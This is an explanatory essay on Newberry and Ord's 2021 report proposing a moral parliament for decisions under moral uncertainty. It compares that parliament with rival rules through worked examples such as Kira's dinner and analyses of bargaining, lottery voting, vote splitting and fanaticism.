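# Newberry and Ord's "The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty" (2021)

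## What problem does the report address, and what did it have to improve on?

Moral uncertainty is being unsure which moral theory is correct, and a person can be unsure of this even if they know all the non-moral facts. In their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do either way, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and learning more about malaria wouldn't settle that.

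Catholic theologians argued over a version of this problem in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits were more permissive. Philosophers then largely neglected the problem until late in the twentieth century. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman still deny that there is a problem, because they hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true morality and not on her beliefs about it.

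*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), a 16-page technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addresses a question from *Moral Uncertainty*, which Ord co-wrote: given the options open to a person and her credences in different moral theories (the probability she gives to each being true), which options are appropriate? Newberry and Ord take this to be a real problem and propose acting as an imaginary parliament would decide, with each theory holding delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it.

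Newberry and Ord use "appropriate" as a neutral technical term, which lets them leave open what kind of "ought" could stand above the "oughts" of the moral theories themselves. Philosophers disagree about this. MacAskill and colleagues define one option as more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. An act can therefore be appropriate even if the person is certain it is wrong. In one of their cases, Susan thinks it as likely as not that the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Option A is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse. Option B seems the most appropriate, even though it is slightly wrong either way.

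### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord test the rival methods on a small example. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, but the pie significantly harms pigs and the linguine significantly harms clams. She divides her credence among four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism, on which the only permissible option is the one that produces the most welfare, but they differ over whose welfare counts. Human Welfare counts only humans, Vertebrate Welfare also counts many other animals but gives molluscs negligible weight, and Animal Welfare counts all animals. The fourth view, No Pork, is deontological, meaning that it rests on rules about kinds of act. Its rule is that eating pork is never permissible.

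| Theory | Kira's credence | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | allowed | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | wrong | allowed | wrong |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | wrong | wrong | allowed |
| No Pork | 20% | wrong | allowed | allowed |

Three established methods give three different dinners.

### Going by credence alone

Under My Favourite Theory, one follows the single theory in which one has most credence. Kira has most credence in Human Welfare, so she orders the pork pie. The rule is very easy to use and requires no intertheoretic comparison, that is, no judgement of how much one theory's gains and losses weigh against another's.

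Newberry and Ord object that the answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 10% to egoism, the view that one ought to serve one's own interest. If she finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes her favourite theory. She may then have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong, even when she could do something she is 90% sure is right.

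Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) defend the rule in *In defence of my favourite theory* by proposing that two theories count as one only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The 98 versions agree about the choice in front of her but differ in a few rare cases, so they count separately, and Tracy must follow utilitarianism, which she thinks is 98% likely to be false. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. That is fair, but someone still has to state the grouping,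 since the principle that Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counts the 98 versions separately.

My Favourite Option avoids the difficulty by choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible. If ten varieties of utilitarianism agree about a choice, their probabilities add up. In Kira's case, the pork pie has a 40% chance of being permissible, the curry 30% (Animal Welfare and No Pork) and the linguine 50% (Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork), so she orders the linguine.

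Newberry and Ord object that the rule ignores stakes, meaning how much depends on the choice according to each theory. If Human Welfare is true, Kira's order affects only whether she gets a little pleasure from the meal and perhaps, modestly, her later welfare. On the other three views, a wrong order would make her complicit in the slaughter of creatures whose welfare counts, or would break an absolute prohibition. Newberry and Ord think those views should have more influence on this decision, but neither My Favourite Option nor My Favourite Theory allows this. The two rules could also never lead Susan to choose option B, since no theory she takes seriously permits it.

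Gustafsson illustrates the stakes objection with numbers. Suppose one option is worth 5 according to the likelier of two theories and 1 according to the other, while the alternative is worth 4 according to both. With credences of 60% and 40%, both rules select the first option, which gains one point if the likelier theory is true but loses three if the other is. He then questions the objection, because three points are more than one only if the two theories measure value in the same unit, and moral theories don't come with exchange rates for converting between their units. This is awkward for Newberry and Ord, who later count the lack of agreed exchange rates against the third method. They could avoid the problem by measuring stakes within a single theory, comparing one decision with others. According to No Pork, this dinner is among the gravest choices Kira will make all week, while according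 to Human Welfare it is among the most trivial. This comparison needs no common unit, but it gives a weaker notion of stakes than their complaint about Kira's linguine seems to rely on.

Gustafsson nevertheless gave up My Favourite Theory, because it can lead to bad sequences of choices over time. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a person is evenly split between the two theories but knows that a new argument will soon move her to 60% in one of them, though she can't yet tell which. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the theory she has come to favour and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she always takes the first option. If either theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so her policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by that theory's own measure, whereas always taking the safe option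 would have been worth 4. Her policy is therefore worse according to every theory she gives any credence to, and the calculation never compares value across theories. Gustafsson shows that the same fault affects My Favourite Option and several other methods that, like Newberry and Ord's parliament, do without intertheoretic comparisons.

### Weighing credence against stakes

The third method, maximising expected choice-worthiness (MEC), takes both quantities into account. It requires a number, called choice-worthiness, for how good each option is according to each theory. One multiplies each number by one's credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives the example of a person who has one third of her credence in Kant's ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, and who could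 tell a lie to avoid a trivial embarrassment. If honesty is worth 10 on the Kantian view and 1 on the utilitarian one, and lying is worth −100 and 2, then honesty totals 4 and lying totals −32. She should therefore tell the truth, even though she thinks lying is twice as likely to be the right choice.

Kira's case contains no such numbers. Newberry and Ord judge that MEC would plausibly favour the curry, the only dish that involves neither pork nor the killing of animals that might matter. How plausible that is depends on how much the clams would be harmed, though Newberry and Ord do not do the calculation. Assume that the three utilitarian views share a unit of welfare and that No Pork is indifferent between curry and linguine. Let d be the enjoyment Kira loses by switching from linguine to curry, and c the harm to the clams. Switching is worse by d on views in which she has 80% credence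 in total, and better by c on a view in which she has 10%. Curry therefore comes out ahead only if 0.1c > 0.8d, meaning the harm to the clams is more than eight times the enjoyment she gives up. Many people who worry about clams at all would accept that. Still, a view in which Kira has only 10% credence would then decide the choice on its own, because the stakes are high if Animal Welfare is true.

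In its extreme form, this problem becomes fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence dictates a person's choices because the stakes it assigns are enormous. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even a tiny insect by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone who thought this almost certainly false could still end up arranging her life around it. MacAskill and colleagues, who defend MEC, describe a worse case. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, but if he gives 1% credence to a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, the expected value of lying is minus infinity. And since any act will be infinitely wrong on some theory with a little credence and infinitely right on another, the expected values of all his options are undefined. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this breaks the method. Their main reply is that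 small chances of vast outcomes cause the same trouble under ordinary factual uncertainty, so a solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too.

Baker doubts that remedies for factual uncertainty also work for moral uncertainty. One favoured remedy is to limit how much value anything can have. But some moral theories set no such limit, and a person who is unsure about morality can't give those theories zero credence just because they are inconvenient. Baker also uses a claim that MacAskill and colleagues accept against MEC, the approach they defend. They accept that for any theory there is another that ranks every option the same way, for the same reasons, with stakes a thousand or a billion times as high. Ordinary moral argument can hardly distinguish the two theories, so it is hard to see how anyone could rule out the one with higher stakes.

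The other objection to MEC is that it needs intertheoretic comparisons, and there is no agreed way to make them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare total utilitarianism, which values the sum of welfare, with average utilitarianism, which values the average. Quadrupling the population while halving average welfare is right on the total view, because the sum doubles, and wrong on the average view. Which error is worse depends on how we set the two scales against each other. If we set them to agree about worlds containing a single person, then in our world of billions the total view almost always determines what MEC recommends, even for someone who thinks that view unlikely. If we set them to agree about worlds of 10^100 people, the average view almost always does.

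They fix this by normalising, which means stretching or shrinking each theory's scale until the theories have "equal say", so that influence follows credence. The obvious method, making the distance between the best and worst options the same on every theory, has implausible results. Someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying, and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, would have to treat a single lie as being as bad as those ten billion lives. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors argue for equating the variance instead. Variance measures how widely a theory's values spread around their mean, so it takes account of all the options and not just the best and worst.

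One can normalise over the options in a single decision or over all the options a person might ever face. The single-decision version is practical, but it can produce circular advice (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it erases the difference between a theory's grave decisions and its trivial ones. The all-options version keeps that difference but requires knowing how eating curry tonight compares with every other conceivable act. Baker objects that normalising makes MEC completely insensitive to stakes. That seems right for the single-decision version, but it is too strong for the all-options version, which removes only the idea that one theory's stakes are higher than another's across the board.

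Newberry and Ord conclude that the objections to My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option "appear fatal", while the debate over MEC continues. They treat MEC as the main rival to their approach. Given Gustafsson's reply about counting, "fatal" is a strong word for their own case against My Favourite Theory. His result about choices over time is a stronger objection, but it came out a year after their report.

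### The parliament before 2021

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Bostrom (2009), a blog post of about a page titled *Moral uncertainty*, describes most of the design. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues before they vote. They believe that a lottery will settle the outcome, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the action with the most votes always wins. This deception is meant to stop a bloc with just over half the seats from having absolute power.

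Bostrom gave the example of a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly vote for her own satisfaction but would make concessions where utilitarians see the most to gain. She might therefore give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Under My Favourite Theory she would give nothing, and under MEC her choice would depend entirely on the exchange rate between the two theories. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and "a bit under-determined".

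The 2021 report adds a comparison of the parliament with its rivals and an argument for it. Newberry and Ord apply the parliament to Kira's case and discuss how large a decision to put before the delegates. They tentatively prefer proportional chances voting, the lottery of the 2009 post, with a plurality count behind the scenes. They also raise objections of their own, and say the result still "falls short of a comprehensive formal specification".

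They also announce a list of requirements that any acceptable method should meet, and never draw it up. One can read most of it off the objections, with a last item from Gustafsson:

1. Dividing a theory into variants that agree about a choice should not change what is appropriate.
2. A theory should have more influence over a decision when, by its own lights, more depends on it.
3. A theory with tiny credence should not be able to dictate choices by assigning enormous stakes to them.
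4. The method should work without an exchange rate between theories, and a real person should be able to use it.
5. Following the method over time should not leave a person worse off according to every theory she takes seriously.

The second and third criteria are in tension. My Favourite Option fails the second and MEC fails the third, and the parliamentary approach has to meet both.

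## How do the delegates bargain and vote?

In Newberry and Ord's preferred procedure, a parliament has 100 delegates, and each theory gets one delegate for every percentage point of Kira's credence in it. A credence of half a percent would require a larger parliament, because delegates can't be divided.

The delegates negotiate before voting on each motion, which is a single decision with a list of options. They can trade votes across motions, add new options, or agree to back a compromise that both sides find acceptable. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion.

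If the option with the most votes simply won, delegates for a theory with more than half the seats would have no reason to negotiate, a problem political theorists call the tyranny of the majority. Newberry and Ord avoid it with proportional chances voting, the lottery from Bostrom's 2009 post, in which an option with ten votes out of 100 has a 10% chance of winning. Small parties therefore always have some chance of getting their way, so large parties have a reason to offer them concessions in return for not voting for options the large parties hate.

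The idea is older than the moral parliament. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) defends it for real groups as "lottery voting", a name he takes from Akhil Amar's 1984 proposal for electing representatives. Everyone votes, and then one ballot drawn at random decides. Each voter has the same chance of being decisive, so the method is democratic and egalitarian without being majoritarian. Saunders thinks the choice between lottery voting and majority rule depends partly on whether the society has a permanent minority, which majority rule can shut out of all influence. A moral parliament is likely to have one, because most people's credences shift slowly and the same theories would keep losing under majority rule.

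Voting theorists also call the procedure "random dictator". Newberry and Ord accept that the mathematics is similar but reject the name, because it suggests that one voter gets her way entirely. In their parliament, the randomly drawn ballot may be for a compromise that the delegate negotiated with the others. But voters under a random dictator could also negotiate before voting. The strength of the distinction depends on how well the delegates' negotiation works.

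Lotteries sometimes select an option that hardly anyone supports, so in the last step Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's deception, in which the delegates believe a lottery will decide but the option with the most votes wins. They admit that real politicians would eventually see through this, but because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't know. Newberry and Ord add that similar stipulations could remove other defects of voting systems, such as the incentive to misrepresent one's preferences.

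### Keeping a deal

An example that is not in Newberry and Ord's report shows how the bargaining is supposed to work. Theory T1 has 60 delegates and theory T2 has 40. Under T1, option A is worth 10, option B is worth 1, and option C is worth 8. Under T2, A is worth 1, B is worth 10, and C is worth 8. If the delegates make no deal, T1's delegates vote for A, T2's delegates vote for B, and A has a 60% chance of winning. The expected value of this vote is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 under T1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 under T2. Both sides do better by agreeing on C, which is worth 8 under either theory.

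The trouble starts when they fill in their ballots.

| How the delegates vote | Expected value for T1 | Expected value for T2 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: T1 for A, T2 for B | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Both keep the deal and vote for C | 8 | 8 |
| T1 breaks the deal and votes for A | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| T2 breaks the deal and votes for B | 5.2 | 8.8 |

The lottery creates a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by voting for its own favourite, whatever the other side does. Moving one vote out of 100 from C to A moves 1% of the probability from C to A, regardless of how anyone else votes, so a delegate who prefers A always gains. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, likewise object that drawing a random ballot gives voters no incentive to choose a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice.

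Newberry and Ord say that proportional chances voting creates a strong incentive to find good compromises. It gives delegates a reason to make deals, but no reason to keep them. The argument therefore needs deals to be binding, and Newberry and Ord never say that they are. This is easy to fix, since anyone who can stipulate what the delegates believe can also stipulate that they keep their word. The rules should include this requirement, because the argument depends on binding deals as much as on proportional chances voting.

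A different ballot could let the delegates reach a compromise without binding deals. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, start from an almost identical case, a body of ten in which six favour A, four favour B, and everyone likes C nearly as much as their favourite. They assume that the voters can talk but can't sign contracts. Each voter fills in two ballots, one naming an option she would accept as a consensus and one naming her favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn favourites ballot decides. Under this rule, T1's delegates can't get 9.2 by deserting C, because that would cancel the consensus and leave them with the no-deal lottery, which is worth only 6.4 to them.

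Under this rule, a single voter can block a consensus. Heitzig and Simmons, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2021), therefore let voters make conditional commitments. A voter can approve an option on condition that the share of voters who withhold approval is below a percentage she chooses. Once it is clear whose conditions hold, the organisers draw one ballot, and the option on it with the most approvals from all voters wins. Suppose all 100 delegates approve C on condition that fewer than 1% withhold approval. If one delegate withdraws, everybody's approval of C lapses and they all fall back on their favourites, so nobody gains by withdrawing. With looser conditions, some of the parties can agree on a compromise while the rest keep their own share of the winning probability. Without the conditions, as Heitzig and colleagues point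 out, a faction can withdraw its approval and free-ride on everyone else's.

### Which deal would they strike?

Binding deals make C available to T1 and T2, but several deals are often possible, and the parties rank them differently. Newberry and Ord name no bargaining model for choosing among them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) supply such a model in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, although they take their inspiration from markets rather than parliaments.

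In their model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that theory. Suppose Jane wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that recommends deworming distant children and one that recommends local soup kitchens. Neither representative has anything to offer the other, so each spends its own share, and Jane's money is split in proportion to her credences. In another case, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which recommends funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that bringing people into existence is wrong and recommends funding contraception. If each representative spent its half this way, the two donations would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the representatives sign a contract to spend everything on nets.

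Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the contract with the largest product of the parties' gains over the no-deal outcome. A contract that gives two parties gains of 4 and 4 has a product of 16, so it beats one that gives them 2 and 6, with a product of 12. The method requires no exchange rate between theories. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the same contract still has the largest product.

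For the many choices that involve nothing divisible, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a chance of deciding by lottery equal to the person's credence in the theory. Before the draw, the representatives can sign contracts about what they will do if they win. In one of their cases, ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries are in another. You can block either shaft and save all the animals in it, or block neither and save some of each. You have equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts for a quarter as much. Saving the giraffes is worth 10 on both views. Saving the canaries is worth 20 on Singer's and 5 on Kagan's. The lottery between these two options is therefore worth 15 to Singer's representative and 7.5 to Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both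 sign a contract to do that, whoever wins.

This is close to Newberry and Ord's procedure, as Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge. A ticket with a 60% chance corresponds to 60 delegates, but the contracts are binding, and the parliament has no binding deals.

A fixed no-deal outcome also removes the problem of blackmail, which Newberry and Ord pass over. In a comment quoted in a 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom said that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that this rule had not been fully specified. Under the lottery, delegates can make threats that would hurt others much more than themselves if carried out. If the earlier example also had an option D, worth −50 according to T1 and 9 according to T2, T2's delegates could threaten to vote for D instead of B. Carrying out the threat would lower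 their own expected value only from 4.6 to 4.2, but it would lower T1's from 6.4 to −14. T1's delegates would concede a great deal to avoid that. In the model of Kaczmarek and colleagues, the no-deal outcome is by definition the one in which each representative does what its theory recommends, so a threat to do something else can't improve anyone's bargaining position.

### A real lottery or the most probable option?

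Sometimes no contract can help. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory on which you should push him and 90% in one on which you must not. One representative wants to make the push as likely as possible and the other as unlikely as possible, so they have nothing to trade. The lottery then leaves a 10% chance that you push George.

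Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two versions of their theory for such cases. In the first, you hold the lottery and act on the result. In the second, the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, but you then take the option most likely to be selected, which here is leaving George alone. Newberry and Ord reject the first version, which is proportional chances voting without the deception. The second is the same as Newberry and Ord's plurality count, since an option's chance in their parliament is its share of the votes.

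The three co-authors could not agree on which version is better. One finds it plausible to randomise in the trolley case and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The objection is that someone who drew the 10% ticket would have to kill George while being 90% sure that this was a terrible wrong. In favour of the most probable option, they add that such a theory is meant to recommend a concrete plan of action, which a lottery doesn't do. Heitzig and colleagues, who defend lottery methods, recommend considering them only for decisions that groups make often and that are not momentous, which rules out killing George but might include Kira's dinner.

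### What the count does to the bargain

The plurality count avoids the lottery, but it can also undo the deal the delegates negotiated. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, suppose that C is worth 6 on both theories instead of 8. T1's delegates would now reject C alone, because they can expect 6.4 without a deal, but they might still accept a mixture of A and C. If A has probability p and C has probability 1 − p, T1 gains 4p − 0.4 over the no-deal outcome and T2 gains 1.4 − 5p. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, which is largest at p = 0.19, so the delegates arrange their votes to give A 19 and C 81. Under the lottery, T1 then expects 6.76 and T2 expects 5.05, both more than they would get without a deal.

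When the votes are counted, C wins outright with 81. T1 values that outcome at 6, less than the 6.4 its delegates could have expected by refusing to negotiate. They accepted C only because they mistakenly believed A would still have a 19% chance of winning.

Deceiving an imaginary delegate wrongs no one, so a defender could reply that only the final choice matters, and C may well be a sensible choice. But Newberry and Ord trusted the outcome because every party had agreed to it on terms that reflected that party's strength, and here T1's delegates did not agree to the outcome that the count produces.

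Now suppose there is no C. T1's delegates vote for A, T2's vote for B, and A wins by 60 to 40. T2 gets 1, where a real lottery would have been worth 4.6 to it. The same thing happens on every motion where the parties disagree, with no compromise available and nothing to trade. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread noticed in 2014 that on a yes-or-no question with no middle option, a small enough minority can never win, however much it cares, and its delegates will never find out. Newberry and Ord say that their arrangement still resists the tyranny of the majority, but it does so only where a compromise exists or the delegates can trade across motions. Few people will object to majority rule in the trolley case, where the minority has 10% of the seats, but it is harder to accept at 60 to 40.

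Newberry and Ord leave open whether the bargainers are the theories or the individual delegates, and the choice affects the result in this example. Kaczmarek and colleagues give every theory's representative equal weight in the product, so credence matters only through the no-deal outcome. If T1 consisted of two identical theories with 30 delegates each, its gain would enter the product twice and A's share would rise from 19% to 22%, which is a mild form of the theory-counting problem. If each of the 100 delegates bargains separately, A's share is 20.8% however T1 is divided. The parliament therefore has an advantage over the marketplace here, provided that its delegates bargain as individuals.

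### Splitting the vote

The count causes a more serious problem when a motion contains several similar options. A commenter called Harras raised this under Bostrom's 2009 post, and the organisers of the *Polymath-style attack* thread reposted the comment. Suppose three theories have 20 delegates each. The first favours option A1, the second A2 and the third A3. Each theory values its favourite at 10, the other two at 9.9 and a fourth option, X, at 0. The other 40 delegates want X and see no value in the rest. X wins with 40 votes against 20, 20 and 20, although the person is 60% sure that X is by far the worst option.

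Real politicians would anticipate this and unite behind one candidate. These delegates, however, believe a lottery will decide the vote. That belief was meant to encourage compromise, but it removes the usual reason to form a coalition. If they vote separately, they expect A1, A2 or A3 to win with a combined probability of 60%, and uniting would not raise that figure. The delegates who favour A2 would even lose slightly by uniting behind A1, since their expected value would drop from 5.96 to 5.94.

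Kira's parliament could have the same problem. If the 20 No Pork delegates and the 10 Animal Welfare delegates vote for the curry, while the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates vote for the linguine, the pork pie wins with 40 votes, even though 60 delegates think it wrong. Only a successful negotiation between the curry voters and the linguine voters would prevent this.

Vote splitting also brings back the objection about counting theories that Newberry and Ord raised against My Favourite Theory. They claim that the parliament escapes it because delegates vote as individuals, so utilitarianism has the same influence whether it has 90 delegates or ten varieties of it have nine each. This claim depends on their condition that all the varieties agree about the choice at hand. Suppose that the ten varieties recommend ten slightly different charities, and that egoism, with ten delegates, recommends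 keeping the money. Each charity gets nine votes and keeping the money gets ten, so the person keeps it even though she is 90% sure that she should give it away. Newberry and Ord criticise My Favourite Theory for the same result.

The parliament doesn't have to use a plurality count at the end, however. A reply in the thread suggests approval voting, in which delegates can approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. If the 60 delegates approve A1, A2 and A3, each of these gets 60 approvals and X gets 40. This works if the delegates approve honestly, which Newberry and Ord could stipulate. But someone still has to specify how good an option must be to earn approval. Delegates can't just approve every option their theory permits, because on a utilitarian view only the best option is permissible, and the delegates for each of the ten varieties would again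 approve only one charity.

Another participant proposed a series of elimination rounds. After each round, the option with the fewest votes drops out, and the delegates forget that they have voted and vote again, each time believing it is the only vote. In the example, the votes for A1, A2 and A3 would gradually shift to one of them, which would then beat X by 60 to 40. This method works without a standard for approval, but a compromise that is nobody's first choice would drop out in the first round unless the delegates had already made a deal to support it.

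## How does the parliament take account of what is at stake for each theory?

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, credence alone determines how many delegates a theory has. A theory gets no extra delegates when a decision is very important by its standards, but its delegates can choose where to use their influence. When several motions come up together, they can give way on motions that matter little to them in return for support on those that matter a lot.

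A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread gave a small example of the effect. In a choice between A and B and another between C and D, theory T1 favours A and C, and T2 favours B and D. The first motion matters twice as much as the second according to T1, and half as much according to T2. Suppose T1 has 60 delegates and T2 has 40, and each side scores 2 for winning its more important motion and 1 for winning the other. If nobody trades, T1's delegates can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from the lottery, and T2's can expect 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If everyone votes for A and D, each side gets 2. Nash bargaining between the two theories leads to nearly this deal, except that ten votes stay on C, and D still wins the count. T2 would win its more important motion even with only 23 delegates. If each side's more important motion mattered ten times as much as its other one, nine delegates would be enough.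 This supports Bostrom's suggestion that the delegates of even a fairly weak theory can get their way on issues they consider extremely important.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, distinguish comparing stakes between theories, which requires an exchange rate, from comparing them within a theory, which means measuring the choice against a typical choice by that theory's own standards. The trade over A and D relies only on the within-theory comparison, so doubling every number on T2's side would leave the deal unchanged.

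### One motion with two options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a person with 60% credence in the view that eating meat is fine and 40% in the view that it is as bad as cannibalism. If eating meat is fine, she prefers it only very slightly, because she also likes vegetarian food. They think it might well be appropriate for her not to eat meat.

If this is the only motion, her delegates have nothing to trade, so eating meat wins by 60 votes to 40. It would win by the same margin if the minority view held that eating meat was only slightly wrong. My Favourite Theory doesn't require her to refrain either, and Newberry and Ord fault that rule for ignoring stakes. My Favourite Option does require her to refrain, because refraining is permissible on both views and eating meat on only one, but it would require this however low the stakes were.

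A real lottery would be no more sensitive to the stakes, because it would give abstaining a 40% chance however bad eating meat was. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that Nash bargaining over two options selects this same lottery if the no-deal outcome gives each theory its worst available result. Considering stakes within each theory can't help, because two options give a theory only one difference in value and no other to compare it with. Letting delegates propose new options doesn't help either, because if the minority offered a vegetarian meal with a free dessert, the majority would vote for meat with a free dessert.

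Participants in the *Polymath-style attack* thread discussed a more abstract version of this case. Its author doubted that one could simply exclude such cases, since a person on her deathbed may have only one important decision left. One reply proposed that the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up. Another proposed adding dummy motions that will never take effect, so that the minority has something to trade. Newberry and Ord adopt neither idea. They claim only that their parliament is "somewhat sensitive" to stakes, which is fair, but their complaint about the rival rules was about a single decision over dinner.

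### Does Kira's parliament choose the curry?

Newberry and Ord think Kira's delegates would most plausibly settle on the lentil curry, and they expect MEC to select the same dish. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, only the ten from Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry. Delegates who oppose a dish have a reason to bargain with others not to vote for it, which leaves the curry. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

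The rankings they describe are enough to cast doubt on this one.

| Theory | Delegates | How its delegates rank the dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | pie, then linguine, then curry |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | linguine, then curry, then pie |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | curry first |
| No Pork | 20 | linguine and curry equal, pie last |

Seventy delegates prefer linguine to curry, and only ten have a reason of their own to prefer curry to linguine. Assume that delegates accept a deal only if it improves the lottery by their own theory's standards. The No Pork delegates will then reject any deal that raises the pie's chance. The Human Welfare delegates, who rank curry last, will reject any deal that raises the curry's chance without raising the pie's. So no deal that all four parties accept can raise the curry's chance.

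A smaller coalition can't make the curry win either. Vertebrate Welfare's delegates gain nothing by switching their votes from linguine to curry, because the pie would still have 40 votes. Without trades on other motions, the curry can get at most 30 votes, from Animal Welfare and No Pork together, and it loses to the pie.

The delegates could more easily make a deal in favour of linguine. Suppose that No Pork's delegates would otherwise split evenly between linguine and curry, and that linguine is halfway between curry and pie on Human Welfare's scale. No Pork could move its ten curry votes to linguine in exchange for Human Welfare moving five votes from pie to linguine. Human Welfare would gain twice as much from No Pork's ten votes as it would lose on its own five, and the pie's chance of winning would drop from 40% to 35%. Linguine, which is also the verdict of My Favourite Option, would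 then win with 55 votes.

For the curry to win, at least 11 Vertebrate Welfare delegates would have to join the 30, for a result of 41 to 40. Animal Welfare's delegates would have to offer concessions on other motions in exchange for those votes. Small concessions might be enough, because Vertebrate Welfare would lose only the extra pleasure Kira takes in linguine, while the harm to the clams may be grave by Animal Welfare's standards. But Animal Welfare must also keep No Pork's 20 votes, and Human Welfare can offer No Pork fewer votes for pork, which Animal Welfare can't. A win for the curry therefore depends on strong preferences about clams, weak preferences about pasta, and other motions on which to trade, but Newberry and Ord's example includes only one motion.

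Their reasoning fits approval voting much better. If each delegate approved every dish she didn't strongly oppose, the curry would get 100 approvals, the linguine 90 and the pie 40.

### Exchange rates and fanaticism

Newberry and Ord say that the parliament is arguably less vulnerable than MEC to the problems of intertheoretic comparison and fanaticism. They are largely right about comparisons, since two parties can bargain without an exchange rate between their values. But each party still needs numbers within its own theory. A No Pork delegate has to know how much a small drop in the chance of pork tonight is worth compared with a concession next week, and she can't obviously work that out from an absolute prohibition. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory ranks gambles by expected value. They admit that some theories don't, and that bargaining handles those no better than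 MEC does.

Participants in the *Polymath-style attack* thread added that the bargaining outcome always matches what MEC would recommend on some exchange rate, although that rate varies with the credences and preferences in the parliament. So a person who uses the parliament doesn't have to supply an exchange rate, but her choices still imply one.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate fanaticism with a donor who is almost certain that she should fund malaria nets and save one child's life. She also has a tiny credence in a religion on which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation, and a soul is astronomically more valuable than a life. Under MEC, the value of a soul can outweigh the tiny credence. If the religion has one of 100 delegates in the parliament, making souls a billion times more valuable doesn't give it a second delegate, and the parliament still funds the nets.

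This protection covers only fanaticism that comes from uncertainty between theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. She devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering. Her doubt is about a fact rather than about which moral theory is right. If her favourite moral theory requires her to maximise expected welfare, its delegates will vote for the insect project, and the parliament gives her no way to restrain them.

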